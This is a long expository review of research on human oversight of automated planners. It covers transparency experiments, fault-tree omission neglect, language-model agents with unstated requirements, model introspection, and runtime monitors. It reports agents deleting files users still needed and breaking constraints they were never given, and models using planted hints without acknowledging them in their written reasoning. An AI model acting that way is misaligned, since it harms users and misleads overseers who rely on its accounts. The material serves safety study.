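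1. The map shows both vehicles, their routes and four factors such as rain. A factor matters only if it lies on a vehicle's route.
2. The Recommender adjusts each vehicle's scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. It then recommends the vehicle with the better result.
3. A bar graph shows the adjusted scores. Above each bar is a symbol for every factor the Recommender took into account.
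4. If the Recommender overlooked the rain, there is no rain symbol above the bar. The rain is still on the map, on the vehicle's route, and in a list of alerts.

A student who compared the map with the graph could therefore see that something was missing. Each student had 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right.

The fuller display clearly raised the hit rate but did not change the correct rejection rate. Students using it also made their correct decisions faster, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more.

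The paper's title is still accurate by the usual measure, which combines the two rates. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. *Sensitivity*, or how well people tell right advice from wrong, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and *bias* is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where a negative value means a tendency to agree. The following figures are invented to show how the measures behave when a fuller display raises only the hit rate.

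| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| Bias, c | −0.16 | −0.38 |

Sensitivity improved here, although people caught no more mistakes than before. The students showed the same pattern, with higher sensitivity and a stronger tendency to agree. This experiment gives no support for the idea that transparency helps operators stop more faulty plans, though a buyer who reads that it "improves accuracy" could easily conclude that.

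The researchers suspect that people do not examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The graph may also encourage agreement because it does the arithmetic for the student, which saves effort when the sum is right. But if the sum leaves out the rain, the graph looks just as finished, and the student has to go back to the map to discover the omission.

Some students may have seen a gap and decided it was harmless. The experimenters had included flaws too small to change the answer in 10% of the right recommendations, so that people would not reject a plan at the first error. The Recommender also sometimes counted a factor but got its effect wrong. The results combine these mistakes with omissions, so they do not show how often people caught a missing symbol.

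### Six experiments together

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task, two of them new. On average, fuller displays raised the hit rate and sensitivity, had no reliable effect on the correct rejection rate, and made people more inclined to agree. All six experiments came from the same research programme. Pooling them makes the estimate more precise but can't show whether experienced operators would behave differently.

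In the first new experiment, the Recommender was right on 80% of missions. The hit rate was 88% with the sparse display and 92% with the fuller one, which amounts to about three more good plans accepted per 100 missions. The correct rejection rate was slightly lower with the fuller display, but chance could explain that difference.

Tatasciore and colleagues also let students choose a display for each mission, reasoning that people are more likely to read information they ask for. The students chose the fuller display on only 41% of missions, although it took no extra time and added little clutter. About a fifth never chose it. They chose it more often on missions they thought were difficult, but a larger financial penalty for mistakes made no reliable difference. Having the choice did not help them catch more wrong plans.

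If designers put the planner's definitions behind a button, operators may not read the ones they need. In the bridge mission, "observation" looks like an easy part of the order, so an operator who behaved like these students would probably not open the page that defines it.

### When the operator has other information

The best evidence for showing people an agent's reasons comes from a convoy experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Sixty participants supervised three vehicles driving through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command. An agent suggested 18 route changes to avoid hazards such as fog. Six suggestions were wrong, and messages from command contained the information participants needed to reject them, for example that a hazard had cleared.

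The experimenters divided the participants into three groups of 20, each with a different message from the agent.

| What the agent's message contained | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The suggested change | 3.25 |
| The change and the reason | 1.14 |
| The change, the reason and the age of the report behind it | 2.65 |

Participants who saw a reason, such as fog, had something specific to compare with the message from command. Those who saw no reasons accepted just over half of the wrong suggestions. Two of the 20 people in that group avoided every mistake, compared with 15 of the 40 who saw reasons.

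Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. This is a problem for the bridge mission, where the obvious repair is to print the date of the camp boundary. Wright and colleagues think the age made the message ambiguous. A report four hours old might still be correct, and nothing on the display helped the participant decide whether it was. With only 20 people in each group, this result should not lead designers to avoid dates altogether, but it does support pairing the date with an expiry rule.

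The first group of 60 knew only about the original route, but participants in a second experiment also received information about the alternative. Reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The age of the report again seemed to do harm, as people performed worse and decided more quickly.

Wright (2016) compared the two experiments in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* and found that people with more information of their own rejected more of the agent's suggestions, whatever its messages contained. They also rejected suggestions they should have accepted, so the higher rejection rate does not by itself show better judgement. But Wright concludes that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from a confusing display. When the agent gave reasons without the age of the report,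 the extra information did not change complacent behaviour.

This makes a recent photograph of the camp a serious alternative to a more elaborate preview for the bridge team. An operator who has seen the new tents can object to the old boundary even if the display shows little detail.

### Telling people what the software considers

A preview could also list the factors the planner uses and leave the operator to work out what is missing. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried something similar with 72 students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An advisory program recommended a turn and was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was necessary. The instructions listed three factors in its recommendations: the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the course, and the rules of navigation. In this task, the rules favoured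 turning right to pass behind the other ship.

The students accepted 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier study by Wickens and colleagues. Both the instructions and the program had changed between the two studies. The earlier program did not consider the rules of navigation at all, so better advice could explain some or all of the difference. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations.

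The students in the new study were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 72% of the correct recommendations to turn and 68% of the incorrect ones.

Pharmer and colleagues argue that the explanation made people more willing to follow correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule. In the new study, 61% followed it. For the earlier study, they report 63% in one part of the paper and 48% in another. If 63% is correct, acceptance of this advice did not increase.

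Even if the list of factors helped, it would mostly help operators who already had a factor such as noise in mind and could check whether it was listed.

### The missing fact was within reach

In each of these experiments, a participant with enough time and attention had some basis for questioning the wrong advice. The overlooked rain was on the map, news about the convoy's route came from command, and both vessels in the ship experiment were moving across the screen. The experimenters had good reason to include this evidence, because without it participants could only reject a plan by guessing, and scoring a guess as a correct rejection would provide little information.

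The design tests only whether people can compare a plan with information in front of them. In the bridge mission, that comparison cannot reveal the noise of the aircraft or the effect of the valley walls on it, because both are missing from the briefing and the plan.

The laboratory results probably overstate how often people would notice an omission in cases like these. People who overlook rain on a map seem unlikely to do better at noticing a factor that isn't displayed anywhere. But the participants were mostly students with seconds to decide. An experienced operator with half an hour might think of things that aren't on the screen.

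The correct rejection rate is a poor measure when neither the reviewer nor the machine has the missing fact, because nobody can reject a plan over a specific problem they have never thought of. But people can still allow for problems that are not on the list, and an experimenter can measure how much they do so.

### A car that will not start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as nuclear plant accidents. The three psychologists chose a failure most people know something about, a car that will not start.

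Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Two more groups saw trees without three of the six named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

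If students noticed what was missing, they should have moved its share to "All Other Problems". Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems, which adds up to 46.8%. Students who saw a tree without the first three should therefore have given 46.8% to "other", but they gave it 14.0%.

The table adds a calculation of what each group would have answered if the removed branches had not existed, with the remaining shares scaled up to 100%. The last row is for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

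| Group and branches removed | "Other" if readers ignored the gap | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they allowed for the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group made almost no allowance for car problems caused by starters, ignition systems or vandals, which its tree left out. The second group allowed only a little more for missing causes, even though its tree left out the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause.

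Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems slightly harsh. Given the same shortened tree, the mechanics allowed for about 40% of what was missing and the students for about 16%. But the comparison includes only 16 mechanics who saw the shortened tree and 13 who saw the full one. The mechanics also failed to account for more than half of what was missing, although people who repair cars for a living know about ignition faults.

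A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If plan previews have the same effect, leaving out a risk makes the whole mission look safer.

One weakness of the comparison is that the "correct" figures are the opinions of people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against records of real breakdowns. Seeing "mischief" in print may have led those people to overestimate vandalism, which would make the 46.8% target too high. But it would have to be far too high to explain an answer of 14%.

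### Why "other" stays small

Psychologists call this insensitivity to missing information *omission neglect*. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, still treated the effect as established 16 years later and set out to test three explanations for it:

- **Availability:** people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that are not on the diagram come to mind less easily.
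- **Ambiguity:** it is unclear where some causes belong, so a reader may count an ignition fault under "battery".
- **Credibility:** readers assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, so anything left over must be minor.

To isolate the effect of availability, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the diagram was and separately observed which causes people could think of on their own.

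Ambiguity may have played a part in the students' 1978 results, but it does not look like the main reason for them. If the students had been counting ignition and starter faults as battery trouble, the battery's share should have grown much more than the others. It grew by 64%, compared with 60% for the fuel system's share and 53% for the engine's.

The credibility explanation is harder to dismiss, and it would make the readers' behaviour more reasonable. An engineer's list of causes usually includes the important ones. An operator who assumes the same of a plan preview is relying on the engineers who built it, as people have to do with most equipment. But nobody asked what could disturb a camp when choosing the items on the bridge planner's list.

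The remedies would differ too. If availability is the problem, operators should write down what could go wrong before they see the preview, so that its list does not limit their thinking. If credibility is the problem, telling them how the list was produced might help.

### Does a general warning help?

The simplest remedy would be to print a line on every preview, such as "This plan may depend on conditions not listed here." The fault-tree students had read a very similar warning in their instructions, that the categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, and they could assign the rest to "All Other Problems." They still assigned less than half of the missing categories' share to it.

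The students who worked with the Recommender were also warned in training that it might not always recommend the best plan. Everyone in both experiments received a warning, so neither experiment shows what people would have done without one. Without a warning, the students might have left even less room for other problems. A direct test would show two groups the same preview and include the warning for only one of them.

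*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* comes closest to such a test. For about half of its participants, the Recommender labelled each piece of advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the researchers explained meant 90% and 60%. When advice was labelled "somewhat confident", people took longer and refused more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Their sensitivity did not change, so they responded to the warning without getting better at finding the mistake. Over the whole session, the labels brought no overall benefit.

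Being more reluctant to accept advice does not always improve decisions. If advice is right 60% of the time and a person can't tell the good from the bad, accepting all of it is better than refusing all of it. The label is useful only if it prompts a check and the check finds something. In a 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so refusing it automatically was a good policy. Many of the pilots did so, and they went wrong when the advice was right.

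Confidence figures did no better in the second ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, which had 56 students. Students who saw the figures accepted 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who didn't see them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the bridge mission, a confidence figure would also leave out the noise.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found a more hopeful result when they told participants how reliable an aid was before each block of missions. A more detailed display helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People may look for mistakes when they expect to find them, which suggests that a warning and a detailed display could work better together than either does alone. However, the aid also made more mistakes in the low-reliability blocks, which gave participants more of them to learn from.

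Teaching people about their own overconfidence has a modest effect. In other experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers. The experimenters then gave a different group a 20-minute lecture on probability and urged them to match their odds to their knowledge. That group gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for only about a third of the questions. At those odds, at least 98% of the answers should have been right, but only 83% were.

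A specific warning would probably have a stronger effect than a general one, and the effect might be too strong. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite the scientists who raised remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as public debate filled with alarming scenarios. "Aircraft noise: not modelled" would almost certainly get the bridge operator's attention, but twenty such lines might make a good plan look reckless, or the operator might start skipping them all.

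## Do language-model planners know more of what they assume?

Unlike a conventional planner, a language model already has a concept of aircraft noise. If the bridge planner were a language model and the operator asked whether its routes might disturb the camp, it could probably explain the risk and suggest a wider orbit. But the operator would have to ask. With these planners, an assumption more often goes unstated because it never comes up than because the software can't express it.

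### Requirements that users leave out

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements. The agent works on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting them is easy, but the phone's audio is set to stereo and balanced far to the right, so each person would hear only one channel and one earbud would be much quieter. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can look up both.

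An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, 4.9%. Newer models have not improved steadily. In *Implicit intelligence* (2026), an updated ranking by Labelbox, the company behind the test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2%, but Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro 43.9%. Longer reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6's score and lowered GPT-5's.

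Many agents failed because they acted without first checking their environment. In one scenario, a user wants to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished reminders. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two highest-scoring models, deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of scenarios, checked the reminders and kept the two recordings the user still needed.

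These pass rates do not show how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents also could not ask the user questions.

### Newer models respond to a visible sign

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which presupposes that there is only one. The database contains two, and the researchers varied what the agent's search tool revealed about the second.

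| What the search showed | 36 earlier models: share of runs that cancelled | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

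The newest models never cancelled a flight when the search result revealed two reservations, whereas earlier models often cancelled the one they could see. But the newest models nearly always cancelled when nothing indicated a second reservation.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better on the last row, and they do not blame the models for it. An agent's choice can depend only on what it reads, so if everything it can read is the same whether there are one or two reservations, it will act before asking just as often in either case. Instructing it to be careful would make it hesitate as often when there is only one reservation as when there are two.

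The same limit applies when map software marks unsurveyed ground as free. A language model that receives only the finished map cannot identify the unsurveyed parts, however much it knows about maps. A date on the camp boundary would at least give it a reason to check whether the record was still current.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when instructions leave out a goal, some context or a constraint. It gave 48 tasks to five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its instructions and carry out its actions. Every task had a full version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information. There were 20,160 runs in total.

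The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. They always checked compliance against the original constraints, even if the agent had not received them.

| Instructions | Completed the task | Complied with the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

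Ambiguous or missing constraints reduced completion by an average of 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, every agent that finished its task broke at least one of them.

A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent usually fails to produce what the user wanted. A missing constraint is easier to overlook because a constraint only rules out some ways of reaching the goal. An agent that has not received it can still finish, and the result may look correct. In one task, the agent has to set permissions on a directory, and the final permissions can be correct even if it read a forbidden credentials file along the way. In the bridge mission, if the commander forgot to mention the camp, the aircraft could still film the bridge until 0600. The preview would show a route over some tents, but only an operator who knew about the camp would object.

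The zero in the last row is a harsh measure, because the agents broke rules that nobody had given them. People might break some of the same rules, but Huang and colleagues did not test people. The result does show that these agents could not be relied on to supply a missing restriction themselves.

The agents seldom asked about constraints either. Huang and colleagues estimated how many runs would have both finished and complied if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with complete instructions. The share would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

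Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, offer a likely reason. They gave coding agents vague instructions for operations such as deleting an old branch of a project. The agents asked more questions when it was unclear which object the user meant, but they acted almost equally often whether a mistake would affect a contained test area (65.5% of runs) or a shared live system (64.0%). Ji and colleagues point out that when the target is unclear, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one is right. A greater danger does not suggest any particular question, and an unstated constraint probably doesn't either.

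Questions can help a great deal when agents ask them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed two details from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete, and its success rate fell to 38.7%. When it had a tool for questioning a simulated user, the rate rose to 80.6%. They also found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas an agent might notice a detail that was missing altogether. A preview that repeats the commander's vague phrase would hide the same mistake from the operator.

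### A well-supported answer to another question

Research agents, which search for documents and write reports with citations, show a similar pattern. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They removed details from research questions, for example by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and scored the answers against the original questions.

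The answers met the user's original need less well, especially when the question was missing its scope or technical terms. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. So a reader could check every reference in a report and not notice that it answered a different question.

Most often, the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the answers of agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the more serious gaps, so this does not mean that stating assumptions made the answers worse. But stating an assumption did not guarantee that the answer fitted the question.

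When the question contained less information, a smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user, and a larger share came from somewhere other than the user, earlier searches or retrieved documents. This suggests that the models filled the gaps from their training.

### Three reasons an assumption is missing from the list

If a language model leaves an assumption out of its preview, there are three possible failures, and each needs a different remedy.

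| Failure | Example in the bridge mission | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the assumption | The model has no information about the new tents, and treats the old boundary as a fact | A recent photograph |
| The model represents it but cannot report it | Training has given the model a habit of treating boundaries as current, and it omits this when asked for its rules | Tests of how its plans change |
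| The model could report it but leaves it out | The model can explain that aircraft wake people, but nobody asks | A direct question |

It can be hard to tell from a bad plan whether the model lacked a fact or had it and did not use it. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of GPT-5-mini to see whether the necessary information had already appeared. In 30 failures in a simulated set of phone and web apps, it was missing in 11 and present but overlooked in 10. In 30 failures at simulated household tasks, it was missing in 8 and overlooked in 20. One agent that had to delete a payment card from several apps deleted it from one and never checked whether the others had stored it.

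There is good evidence that models leave out things they could report. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer without a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only the question itself, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time.

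Those figures somewhat overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. But Zhao and colleagues found the same gap with a plain fact. Most of their earlier models could report that the search had counted two reservations, yet most of the models that could do so still cancelled one reservation in at least a quarter of runs.

A direct question is less useful when a model has learned a rule it cannot list. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list its constraints, it named an average of 0.16 out of five, fewer than before training. The failure was limited to listing, and the model's other reports about avoidance were more accurate than predictions from its internal signals. An operator may therefore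 learn more by asking about one assumption at a time than by asking for all of them.

### How well can models describe themselves?

A model's description of its own workings may be a plausible guess. To test whether any of it depends on the model's internal state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a known concept in the model:

1. He recorded the model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. The difference was a pattern that represented capital letters.
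2. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought".
3. He compared its answers with those from runs in which he had added nothing.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best strength and place in the network. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may invent other details of what they report. The result also varied widely between concepts. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the detection rate was below 32% for 258 of 500 concepts.

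A model may represent something internally but deny it until it is given the right prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that researchers had injected anything, although its internal signals showed that it had detected the injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

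An assumption in a plan may be harder for a model to report than an injected concept, because a habit such as treating a stored boundary as current would be part of the model's normal activity. Evidence on whether models know their own learned tendencies is therefore more relevant, and it is mixed.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors. The trained models could then report those weights, which untrained models could not guess. However, the models may have learned a fact about themselves during training and later recalled it, without observing how they made a decision.

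Another approach tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same evidence does. If so, the first model has some *privileged access* to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment by Binder and colleagues found this advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

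A model can also predict a particular answer without knowing its general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, across four families of models, that training improved predictions of how a model would respond to a particular prompt but not the model's knowledge of how it tended to behave. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models described their own preferences, and other models that read the descriptions did not come to share them, except in the case of a model whose preferences came from an explicit written policy. This suggests that a planner may be better at reporting a written rule than a default it picked up in training.

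### A list written after the plan

Suppose an interface has the model produce a plan and then list its assumptions. The model writes the list as new text after reading the order and the finished plan, and it can draw on what it has learned about such lists. "Weather remains suitable", "fuel is sufficient" and "the radio link holds" would suit almost any reconnaissance flight. A second model that had no part in the planning could write much the same list.

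Each line may be true without having influenced the route. Lindsey distinguishes truth from influence by requiring self-reports to be both accurate and *grounded*, meaning that the report would change if the internal state it describes were different. An explanation can also leave out a real influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports experiments in which models used planted hints to answer questions but acknowledged the hints in only a minority of their written reasoning.

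Asking a model to list its assumptions before it plans does not solve the problem, because it may ignore the list when planning. Training models to write better lists could also backfire. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary training on self-reports taught a model to produce them without using the internal signal they were supposed to describe. The researchers reduced this bypassing by altering the signal during training.

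Even an unfaithful explanation can help a reader notice a mistake. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents helped verify an operating system. The agents made too many implicit assumptions for the team to review, and a bad one could stall the work for no obvious reason. The team found that asking a fresh agent to explain the state of the project and its plan often exposed the bad assumption. The team knew the project well, so an operator who knows less about the planner's work would probably catch fewer errors this way. The same limit applies to checks that a model writes for its own programs.

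### Negating an assumption

An operator or engineer can test a listed assumption by making it false and seeing whether the plan changes. Suppose the bridge planner lists "People in the camp cannot hear the aircraft." The test would run as follows:

1. Write three versions of the order. One does not mention noise, one adds that people in the camp cannot hear the aircraft, and one adds that they can. Everything else stays the same.
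2. Give each version to the planner in a new session, so that it cannot see its earlier plan or list and adjust the new plan to match.
3. Repeat each version, perhaps 20 times, because a language model can produce different plans from the same order.
4. Compare the feature of the plan that the assumption should affect, here the distance between the aircraft and the camp.

The version that confirms the assumption is necessary because mentioning noise may by itself change the plan. Suppose the aircraft stay at least two kilometres from the camp in 3 of 20 plans when the order does not mention noise, 2 of 20 when it says people cannot hear the aircraft, and 17 of 20 when it says they can. The original plan then depends on people not hearing the aircraft, and the operator should find out whether that is true.

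If the three figures were 3, 2 and 4, the listed assumption would have little or no visible effect on the plan. The model might have listed it because it sounded sensible, or it might have understood the noise problem but passed the mission to a route planner that has no variable for noise. In either case, the line would not be evidence that the plan allows for noise.

An unchanged plan can also be a good one. If the aircraft were already five kilometres away, they might have no reason to move. Or there might be two reasons for the same route, such as the camp and a power line beside it, so removing one changes nothing. The engineer would then have to change both together.

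Researchers already test explanations in a similar way. *Would this change your answer?* tests claims about a model's behaviour by changing its input and observing the result. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a reader of a model's explanation can predict its answer to a changed question. An operator could test a plan preview the same way, by using the list to predict which changes would move the aircraft.

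Testing a list of ten assumptions, with three versions for each and 20 repetitions per version, would take 600 plans. Software could produce and compare them before a mission if time allowed. An engineer could test every assumption on the list this way, but not the effect of the valley walls on the sound, unless the model or somebody on the team had mentioned it.

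## Can a system notice that an assumption it never named has failed?

If nobody on the bridge team has thought of the valley walls, no test of the planner's listed assumptions will cover them. But if the walls carry engine noise into the camp, lights will come on and people will leave their tents, which is not in the plan. A *runtime monitor*, which checks a system while it acts and raises an alarm when something departs from expectations, could react to those signs without any information about the cause.

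Engineers build runtime monitors in two main ways. One is to write down the conditions a plan relies on and check each of them. This can reveal trouble early and identify the cause, but it covers only the conditions the engineers thought of. The other is to have the software predict what should happen and compare that with what does happen. This can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but often later, and only if the failure changes something the software measures.

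### Checking a list of assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which designers list the assumptions a robot's algorithms rely on and attach a check to each one. In one test, a simulated robot had to get through a maze to its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. Its mapping software assumed that the robot was blue, the charger was red, and nothing else was blue or red. Its route planner assumed that only the robot moved, and its controller assumed that the wheels drove it straight ahead at the expected speed.

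The method turns the results of these checks into a forecast:

1. While the robot drives, each check reports how well its assumption holds.
2. The software searches its records of earlier runs for moments when the checks gave similar reports.
3. Each similar moment supplies a factor η, the time the robot still needed divided by the time its planner expected. If the robot has driven for 40 seconds, its planner expects another 50 and η is 2, the forecast is 40 + 2 × 50 = 140 seconds.
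4. The software gives closer matches more weight. The total weight of those that forecast an arrival within the limit is the estimated chance of success.

In four mazes, the correlation between the rate of detected violations and the time the robot took was between 0.78 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid of cells and on a real robot arm that arranged nine blocks on a table. By halfway through the allotted time, the forecasts in all three studies separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. However, the researchers mostly disturbed things the designers had listed, such as the camera and the wheels.

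The method did less well where the list had a gap. In the grid, the researchers added walls during a run, and the robot repeatedly hit them. The list had no check for collisions, so the forecast based on it took about seven more moves to respond. In the block test, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The check for moving objects did not work properly, and the forecast remained optimistic for the full minute this went on. The checks did detect a damaged wheel, but no earlier run had included such severe damage, so the software kept predicting success while the robot drove in circles.

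The designers expected to miss some assumptions, so they added *progress checks*, such as the robot's average speed or the number of blocks in place. These showed within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm would fail, without any information about the person moving the blocks. They were slower when the camera failed after a good start, because early progress kept the average high. A follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), added a second estimate of whether the forecast itself was right. This estimate depends partly on how much the current readings differ from earlier experience, which could help in a case like the damaged wheel.

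All this checking took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for driving the robot. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be infeasible to identify every assumption. They suggest labelling widely used robotics tools with the assumptions built into them, so that each new team does not have to rediscover them. In the radio mast example, such a label would have warned the engineers that the map layer treats unknown ground as free.

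Engineers can also compute some assumptions from a model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. From a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, their method derives the least restrictive condition on the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. A runtime monitor can then check whether the estimates meet that condition. The condition is complete for that model, but it doesn't account for anything the model leaves out, such as ice.

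Ruchkin and colleagues combine such checks into a single figure. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and their simplest rule multiplies the estimates. Three independent assumptions at 95% each would give about 86%. In tests on a simple simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. But an assumption without a monitor doesn't lower the figure, just as engine noise didn't lower the bridge planner's 97%.

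### Comparing predictions with results

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that a list of assumptions cannot be enough. Like Lehman and Ramil, they think a complex task rests on too many assumptions to list, and they add that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also cannot be certain beforehand which ones will matter. A false assumption may even be harmless. In the paper's example, a delivery truck has to avoid a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts, but it may get through even with a poor plan because the gang's motorcycles break down.

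Their alternative, *factorized machine self-confidence*, assesses the whole decision process with five questions. Did the system understand what the user wanted? Does its model match the world? Is its planning algorithm good enough for the task? Are the likely outcomes acceptable? How did similar tasks go in the past? Israelsen and colleagues present this as a complement to checking assumptions. They worked out detailed calculations only for the planning algorithm and the likely outcomes, and both rely on the system's own model, including its gaps.

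The question about whether the model matches the world is the one that could expose an unnamed assumption. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a way to answer it while a robot is moving:

1. Before the robot leaves, a simulator predicts its position at each moment, with a range of likely values.
2. Once a second, the software compares the robot's actual position with the prediction. It calculates a *surprise index*, the total probability of all results less likely than the observed one. The index is near 1 for an ordinary result and near 0 for a very surprising one.
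3. If the index for any monitored variable falls below a threshold, the software reruns the simulation with what the robot has since sensed. It then reports a new estimate of the chance of success.

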